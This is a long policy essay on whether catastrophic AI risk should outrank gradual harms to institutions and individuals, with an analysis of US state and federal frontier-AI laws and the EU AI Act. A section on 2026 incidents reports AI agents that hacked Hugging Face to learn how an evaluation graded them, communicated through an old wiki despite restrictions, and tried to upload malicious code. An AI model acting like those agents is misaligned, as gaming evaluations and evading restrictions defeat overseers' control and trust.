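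The last philosophical objection to putting catastrophic risk first is that extinction looks politically neutral because almost everyone opposes it. Dignity and fair treatment are much harder to quantify, so calculations tend to leave them out. In a rights-based view, a government can't excuse wrongly accusing thousands of families of fraud by pointing to benefits elsewhere.

The point about rights is a good one. The point about probability applies to both sides, since weak evidence can't show that the risk is either large or negligible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving the whole category a low priority. The charge of inevitability doesn't fit Krueger, who wants a ban because he thinks governments could stop the technology.

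Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on long-term risk suits the industry. In their view, the risk never threatens the business model, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. A technical definition of risk helps the company too because, as Domino and Weedon objected, it leaves the laboratories in charge.

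*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers some evidence that companies do not ignore present harms, noting that their recent communications show strong concern about harms that could damage their brands. In any case, a company's motive for promoting a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

A bigger difficulty is that the most certain present harms fall on individuals, while there is still little evidence that AI has damaged any particular institution. Someone who ranks harms strictly by certainty should put the harm to a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud well ahead of harm to the public comment process. Like the case for preventing catastrophe, the case for protecting institutions depends on a forecast, though usually a less dramatic one.

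### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that catastrophic risk does not call for drastic measures. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations adapt slowly, and they expect people to stay in control of AI. They recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe, and warn that drastic action against an imagined superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

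Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain that nuclear nonproliferation works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so to keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license releases and restrict open models. It might have to do the same for the next powerful technology. Even then, a breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat these controls.

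Their main example of resilience is computer security. Early internet worms spread so fast that teenagers could take down major websites, and attackers had the advantage for a while. Software makers responded by improving their testing and repairs, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years and are now used mainly for defense.

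For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps an attacker still has to take after getting advice from an AI, such as buying materials, using specialised equipment and acquiring practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials would help against any attacker, whether or not they used AI. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse could kill millions of people, but she also prefers resilience because she expects strict nonproliferation to fail and to damage freedom.

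Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for why governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a few companies by executive order is much easier, and more satisfying because it puts the burden on whoever created the risk.

Resilience is a reason to care about institutions even for someone worried only about catastrophe, since an overloaded agency can't build an early warning system. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation in November, called resilience the most neglected defence. It described institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

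Resilience is weakest against extinction, where the case for focusing on catastrophe is strongest, because nobody would be left to adapt. It relies on the worst outcomes being very unlikely, or on danger growing slowly enough for defences to keep up. The AI Futures Project disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. Resilience also has limits against gradual harm. An agency can hire more people to read its mail, but if citizens lose their economic leverage over the state, there is no obvious way to restore it.

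### Shared causes and shared remedies

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a system that escapes control. This resembles the accumulative risk described earlier. Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain in which rights violations weaken democracy, a weakened democracy can't coordinate, and the world fails to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is hard to model.

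Work on one kind of harm can also make the other easier to deal with. A second Lawfare essay argues that once lawmakers have rules for immediate harms, they can amend those rules as AI advances instead of starting from nothing. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the general claim in its title.

Protection for whistleblowers, liability for companies and access for outside investigators would help with both gradual and catastrophic harms. Other remedies address only one kind, such as testing whether models can help with pathogens or hiring more staff for an overloaded appeals office. Some remedies conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the open release of models might help prevent uncontrollable AI, but could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies.

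Loi and colleagues doubt that the two sides can cooperate at all while one of them treats extinction as outweighing everything else. Whether extinction does outweigh everything else depends partly on arithmetic.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an official can fund a small team for a year. The team could work directly on preventing a catastrophe or on protecting an institution. The numbers that follow are invented.

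A catastrophe would cause 10 million units of harm, and *p* is the chance that it happens. If the team works on prevention, it removes a share *r* of that chance, so *r* measures tractability. The expected benefit is

*p* × *r* × 10,000,000.

If the team works on the institution instead, it prevents 20 units of harm for certain. It may also make a catastrophe less likely. Let *k* be the share of the chance of catastrophe that exists only because the institution is weak, and suppose the team repairs one thousandth of that weakness. The expected benefit is then

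20 + *p* × *k* × 0.001 × 10,000,000.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Share removed by prevention (*r*) | Share due to the weak institution (*k*) | Benefit of prevention | Benefit of protecting the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 120 |
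| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 500 | 520 |

If the institution has no effect on the chance of catastrophe, and prevention reduces that chance by 1 part in 10,000, prevention is the better choice whenever the chance is above 2 percent. If prevention is a tenth as effective, the chance has to be above 20 percent. People usually disagree about both how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can do much to prevent it.

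The last column of inputs is the share of the danger that comes from the weak institution. When that share is 5 percent, the break-even point rises from 2 to 4 percent. At 10 percent, protecting the institution is better however likely the catastrophe is, because it removes as much of the danger as working on the catastrophe directly and also prevents the 20 units of ordinary harm.

The same applies to a bigger catastrophe. If the official counts trillions of future lives, the 20 units become irrelevant, but the official still has to ask which team removes more of the danger. So Loi and colleagues go too far when they say that expected-value reasoning must override present concerns. It does so only if institutions contribute little to the risk, and the path they describe from violated rights to collapse suggests that institutions may contribute a lot.

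For most institutions, though, *k* is probably tiny. What happens to the South Coast air district's inbox, for example, will not noticeably change the odds of human extinction. A public health agency, a national legislature or a regulator that oversees AI laboratories could matter much more, but nobody has produced a credible figure for any of them. The 2022 paper on existential risk factors leaves such estimates to future research. Repairing even a thousandth of a legislature's weakness in a year may also be far beyond one small team.

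The model leaves out several other things. The tenth team to work on a problem usually achieves less than the first, which is why Todd's test favours neglected problems and why an official with many teams would probably divide them among problems. Prevention can also damage institutions if a government enforces it with emergency powers, and that damage should count against it. Someone who agrees with AlgorithmWatch about rights might refuse to put a false accusation on the same scale as a risk of death. They could first set aside enough money to protect basic rights and use the calculation only for the rest.

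### Is attention a fixed pool?

Much of the debate over priorities rests on the assumption that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that funding and academics' time are limited, and that people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They therefore expect alarm about extinction to draw effort away from known harms.

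*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on this question. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

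The participants then rated AI's capability to cause different kinds of harm. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the harms were and how serious they would be. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points.

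One result suggested that existential warnings might distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third study found no such drop. Participants in the third study consistently considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

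These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or job losses. They don't show what happens to budgets. A survey respondent can give every harm the highest rating, but a minister has a limited budget, and a committee that spends a morning on bioweapons can't use that time for hearings on benefit fraud systems. The participants also read only five headlines, which is not much like years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding about individuals but says that questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

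Budgets can also grow. A government frightened by catastrophic risk may create an AI agency that it would never have funded to study biased hiring software, and the agency's staff may later work on both problems. Legislative time is harder to expand, and so is the supply of experienced people, since training them takes years.

Some versions of the distraction argument also get cause and effect backwards. One holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. To test whether talk of catastrophic risk distracts governments, researchers would need to compare similar legislatures and see whether those that took up the issue then did less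 about other AI harms.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used in 2024 described dangers that were still largely hypothetical. According to Grossman, fears of extinction spread to the general public in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. That figure is one person's opinion, with all the weaknesses that Loi and colleagues describe, and is weaker evidence than the escaped agents.

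In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised some of their views after incidents involving OpenAI agents. Some agents had attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Others had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release.

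They kept their main argument, writing that known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, so companies should be liable for what their agents do and should invest more in controlling them. They also saw support for their view that AI's dangers emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

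The incidents weaken a claim on each side. People who want to put present harms first can no longer call loss of control purely speculative, although none of the steps that Richards and colleagues listed, such as a fully automated supply chain, has happened. People who put catastrophe first can't assume that the first failure will leave no chance to learn, because this one did little lasting damage and gave investigators plenty to examine. A more capable swarm might do more damage and leave less chance to learn. The breach also shows that a known safeguard does little good if a company doesn't use it. Competitive pressure gives companies a reason to neglect safeguards, whether they protect computer networks or benefit claimants.

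## What US frontier AI laws make developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI company uses the safeguards it knows about. US legislators have responded mainly with transparency laws, which make developers of frontier models publish their safety plans and summaries of some tests. California's SB 53, the first of these laws, took effect in January 2026. Nearly every duty in it depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", most of which legislators in New York, Illinois and Congress have copied. SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess any harm outside that definition, however large. They must report such a harm only if a loss of control, or unauthorised access to the model's trained parameters, kills or injures someone.

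### The tests in California's definition

SB 53 applies to models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it passes four tests:

1. It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.
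2. The harm would come from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.
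4. No exclusion applies. The law excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The statute requires both the casualty threshold and one of the three kinds of conduct, so a model that might escape its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably do damage on that scale. A summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

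### Five cases

Suppose a large developer's frontier model plays a part in each of the following cases. All the figures are invented.

If a man with no training in chemistry used a model's expert instructions to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people in a railway station, the case would meet every test. It would not if he could have found much the same instructions in a library, so the developer has to judge how much its model adds to what is already published.

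California's definition of catastrophic risk would cover an AI agent that, working without human supervision, attacks a payment network and destroys $1.5 billion of property. If a criminal gang supervised the agent throughout, the same damage would not count unless the model also evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition covers a model that helps people make nerve gas, but not one that only helps them hack.

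Suppose a political consultant uses a cloned voice to tell 100,000 people that the election has moved to Wednesday. Of these, 20,000 stay home, and a candidate for governor loses by 5,000 votes. Nobody is injured and no property is lost, so the case fails the size test. It also fails the conduct test, because a person planned the calls and voter suppression isn't on the list.

If an advocacy group sent an air quality board 20,000 AI-drafted letters and the board dropped a rule, the letters would injure nobody directly. A legal case would fail even if the lawyer counted people who later died from polluted air and described the whole campaign as a single incident, because drafting a polite letter is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

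If a benefits office used a model to assess claims and wrongly refused 200,000 people over six years, at an average loss of $6,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the lost benefits might meet its $1 billion threshold. But the law requires the losses to come from a single incident, and these would come from 200,000 separate decisions. A caseworker who made the same mistakes would not be guilty of theft, one of the crimes the law lists. If the office were federal and acted lawfully, SB 53 would also exclude the case.

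| Case | Large enough | Single incident | Listed conduct | Free of exclusions | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote-suppressing robocalls | No | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
| Flood of public comments | Probably not | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
| Wrongful benefit denials | Arguably | Probably not | No | Depends on the agency | No |

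All three gradual cases fail the conduct test, so lowering the thresholds would not bring them in. Even if California set its threshold at one injury or one dollar, the law would not cover the comment campaign. The conduct test also excludes some sudden harms. The strike on the Iranian school passes the size test, but if officers reviewed and approved the target, it did not involve an unsupervised AI system. If the strike was lawful, the exclusion for federal activity also applies.

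The definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's law is unlikely to widen by itself. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three other definitions, the ones that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must review the framework every year. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

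Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can include all this in its usual model report.

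Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company. Frontier developers also send the office reports of critical safety incidents. Both are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. From 2027, the office will give the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents that combines them and leaves out names.

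Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The parts of the report most relevant to gradual harm are the intended uses and general restrictions. If a developer forbids customers to impersonate candidates, for example, a reader could learn that the rule exists, but the developer doesn't have to disclose how many customers broke it, how it found them or what it did next. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false statement about a model's effect on elections would be illegal only if it broke some other law.

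The protection for employees who report problems has similar limits. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that the protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that a company's model was misleading voters would have to rely on another law for protection.

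### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than California's law in several ways. As Gluck describes it, a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

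The original bill also had a longer list of dangerous conduct, which included anything a model did with limited human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. An illegal voter-suppression campaign that a model ran largely by itself would have met this condition, but not the separate requirement for deaths or damage.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the original text with text from California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also narrowed the list of conduct the act covers and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days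 in California.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, in July 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes duties much like California's, including publishing a framework that explains a model's potential to create catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the size limits that determine which developers must comply "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

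Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks each year whether the developer complies, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. Only the state can enforce the law, and private citizens have no right to sue under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

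An audit is an improvement because the public otherwise mostly has to trust a company's account of its own conduct. But the audit still covers only catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes quarterly risk summaries that developers send confidentially to the state's emergency agency, and these also cover only catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore certify that a developer fully complied with the law in the same year that its model caused all 200,000 wrongful denials.

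### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps California's thresholds and single-incident test. It closes one gap in California's law by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so a developer would have to consider a model that gives a criminal gang help with such weapons that it couldn't get from public sources. It also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Both changes extend coverage of sudden harm, but neither addresses the robocalls, the comments or the benefits office.

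The outside checks would be stronger than those in Illinois. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, initially for up to 45 days.

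These licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test is odd because benefits of every sort seem to count, but harms count only if they are catastrophic. If a model made legal documents cheaper, for instance, the savings could count in its favour, but delays from an overloaded court would not count against it.

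The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold for frontier models, but not lower it. That makes sense if today's frontier models soon become ordinary, but it would be a problem if more efficient training let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

An earlier draft of the wider package, called the Great American AI Act, had a few provisions on other subjects, including higher penalties for AI fraud and money for research and AI literacy (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). But Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described the draft as focused on catastrophic risk, like the state laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's disclosure duties closely followed the states'.

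Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. On this description, even the chemical attack at the railway station would not qualify. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

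Many safety advocates disliked the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Under the draft, a judge, not an agency, could halt a model, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*.

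Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) quotes this reply and answers that people take a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. Anthropic then said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The critics' main objection, that the bill would do too little to prevent catastrophes, had little to do with gradual harm.

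### Election laws and free speech

Other US rules cover gradual harms, but they mostly apply to people who use AI rather than its developers. More than two dozen states have laws on deceptive AI media in elections. Some require labels on manipulated images or recordings, while others ban certain deceptive material in the weeks before a vote.

In 2024 California passed two of the broadest laws on deceptive election content. One banned distributing certain kinds of it, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban because it violated the constitutional right to free speech. He also struck down the platform law, because Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The case did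 not involve a third California law, which requires political committees to disclose AI-generated or substantially altered material in their advertisements.

In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban, without deciding whether it violated free speech. Kohls, who was also a plaintiff in this case, made parodies that the law didn't cover, and the other plaintiff had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The judge also excluded a statement from the state's misinformation expert because it included citations that a chatbot had invented. The social media company X filed another challenge that April.

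Legislators have more freedom to ban lies about how to vote. In 2018 the US Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Legislators can therefore ban the invented call about a Wednesday election much more easily than a satirical video.

Authorities responded to the real New Hampshire robocalls under existing law, without relying on a disclosure by the company whose model had cloned the voice. In February 2024, soon after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on robocalls. It later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025.

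### Provenance and training data

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio those systems produce. They must also offer the public a free tool to check for the markers. Legislators postponed these duties from January to 2 August 2026. Large online platforms have until January 2027 to start showing users the provenance information attached to a post, which describes where the content came from and whether somebody altered it.

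This could help a newspaper check a suspicious photograph if the person who made it used a covered system and nobody removed the marker. It would not have helped the South Coast air district, because the law doesn't cover text.

A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a general summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Developers must say, for example, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and when they collected it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech.

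A published summary might help an outsider ask why a model has little information about a minority language, or why it repeats one country's view of a border dispute. But a general summary provides far less evidence than an auditor would need, and the law doesn't require developers to study how their choice of data affects public debate.

### Automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, came closest to covering the benefits case. It applied to AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, health care and essential government services. Its requirements did not depend on harm reaching 50 deaths or coming from a single incident. Organisations that used these systems would have had to assess the risk of discrimination and tell people when AI helped decide their case. People would have received the main reasons for a decision that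 went against them, and usually a chance to appeal to a human.

Colorado's law was never really tested in practice. The state first postponed it to June 2026. xAI then sued on 9 April, and the US Department of Justice joined the case against the state two weeks later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. By June, legislators had advanced a narrower replacement that Governor Jared Polis was expected to sign.

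California has rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules don't apply to government agencies, so they would not cover the benefits office.

Federal agencies have separate instructions. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and give people a way to appeal. Agencies also publish lists of their AI uses. A later administration can withdraw the memorandum without a vote in Congress.

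The US Constitution sometimes provides a stronger remedy. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and cut many of them. When people asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the scheme denied them due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The case took four years to reach that ruling, and it concerned only a spreadsheet. The disclosure came because people who had lost money sued, which nobody can do on behalf of a public comment process.

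### The case for a narrow definition

Under a narrow definition, developers know which dangers to test for, and a regulator can check whether they published the results. Under a broader one, two reasonable officials might disagree about whether AI had damaged a public process with the 20,000 letters or helped 20,000 people to speak. A developer that faces a million-dollar fine needs to know in advance how the state will decide.

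Free speech concerns strengthen this argument. If a law required developers to assess "harm to democracy", officials would have to decide which political messages were harmful. The judge who rejected California's deepfake ban would probably object to that too. A law about weapons and cyberattacks avoids most of this problem.

Supporters also say that a narrow bill can pass. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam calls the bill imperfect but wants one that can get through this Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US and foreign proposals for frontier models increasingly rely on the same measures, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments for a set of severe harms. A broader law can face early legal challenges, as in Colorado,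 where a developer sued to block the state's law and the federal government joined the case before anyone had to comply.

California's history complicates the argument from feasibility. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators removed several requirements, including annual audits, a way to shut a model down completely and duties that began before training. Both bills focused on catastrophes and covered nearly the same kinds of harm, so SB 53 succeeded because it demanded less of developers. Newsom had also complained that SB 1047 didn't account for whether people used a model in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and SB 53 largely doesn't either.

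The definition is also less clear than it looks, because lawyers could dispute whether a faulty update that caused 200,000 wrong decisions is one incident, or how much human oversight is "meaningful". Those questions seem at least as hard to answer as whether a message told voters the wrong election date.

The case for clarity is weaker for disclosure rules than for laws that impose liability or let officials stop a release, because a legislature can require developers to disclose a fact without first deciding that the fact is dangerous. Developers already have to list the languages their models support. A law could also make large developers publish how many accounts they closed for impersonating candidates, or how many public agencies use their models to decide claims.

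Such counts would be incomplete, because a developer may not know what its business customers build, and nobody can count every use of a model that people run on their own computers. Companies might also challenge the duty as compelled speech, as xAI did with the law on training data. Still, a state would learn more about gradual harm from these counts than it now does from SB 53, and officials would not have to judge anyone's political opinions.

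### What federal preemption would do

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can also stop states from regulating a whole subject, which is called preemption. AI companies often support this because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

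In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal in a 99–1 vote (eWeek). The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ban. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft's safety framework the best yet proposed in Congress, but thought that the bill as written would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

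The FRONTIER Act is much more limited. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new", so existing state duties could arguably stay. But its sponsors want one national standard, so a court would probably conclude that it overrides most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The public would lose rather little, since the federal duties are similar and in places stricter. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than the earlier draft but still in need of "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

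States could still regulate how people and organisations use AI, protect children and control what their own agencies buy, so the effects on each group of laws would be quite different.

| Group of laws | Status in late 2026, unless dated | Probable effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027 | Federal duties replace most of them |
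| Election deepfake laws | Many in force; courts struck down two in California | Little or none |
| Provenance and training-data laws | California's duties began in 2026, with more due in 2027 | None, unless a duty concerns catastrophic risk or incidents |
| Automated-decision laws | Colorado's blocked, with a replacement awaiting signature in June; California's business rules start in January 2027 | Little or none |

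The part on incidents has a less obvious problem. It would bar states from making developers report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include the failure of a safety measure. This wording covers more than catastrophes. If a state required developers to report failures of their protections against fake election recordings, a court could find that the federal law forbids the requirement, even though that law would not require developers to report such failures to anyone.

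The executive branch has put more pressure on laws about everyday harm. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the team has to win in court. The order also called on the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that change what a model produces. Neither this explanation nor a second agency document the order called for had appeared when Faegre Drinker published *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, which described states as in a "holding pattern". According to Jung, the team's first success was the case against Colorado, whose law would have entitled people like the 200,000 in the benefits example to a reason and an appeal.

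## How the EU treats risks to democracy

The European Union covers sudden and gradual harms in the same law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for "systemic risks", which can include damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It also has rules for particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a welfare benefit or trying to influence voters. The Digital Services Act, an older law on online services, adds duties about elections for the largest platforms and search engines. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that ChatGPT belongs in this group.

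As written, the EU's approach goes much further than California's law, but its effect in practice depends largely on a few words in the definition of systemic risk.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The model rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing, for example because a great many businesses use it.

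A risk from such a model is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the value chain, which means the companies and products that build on the model.

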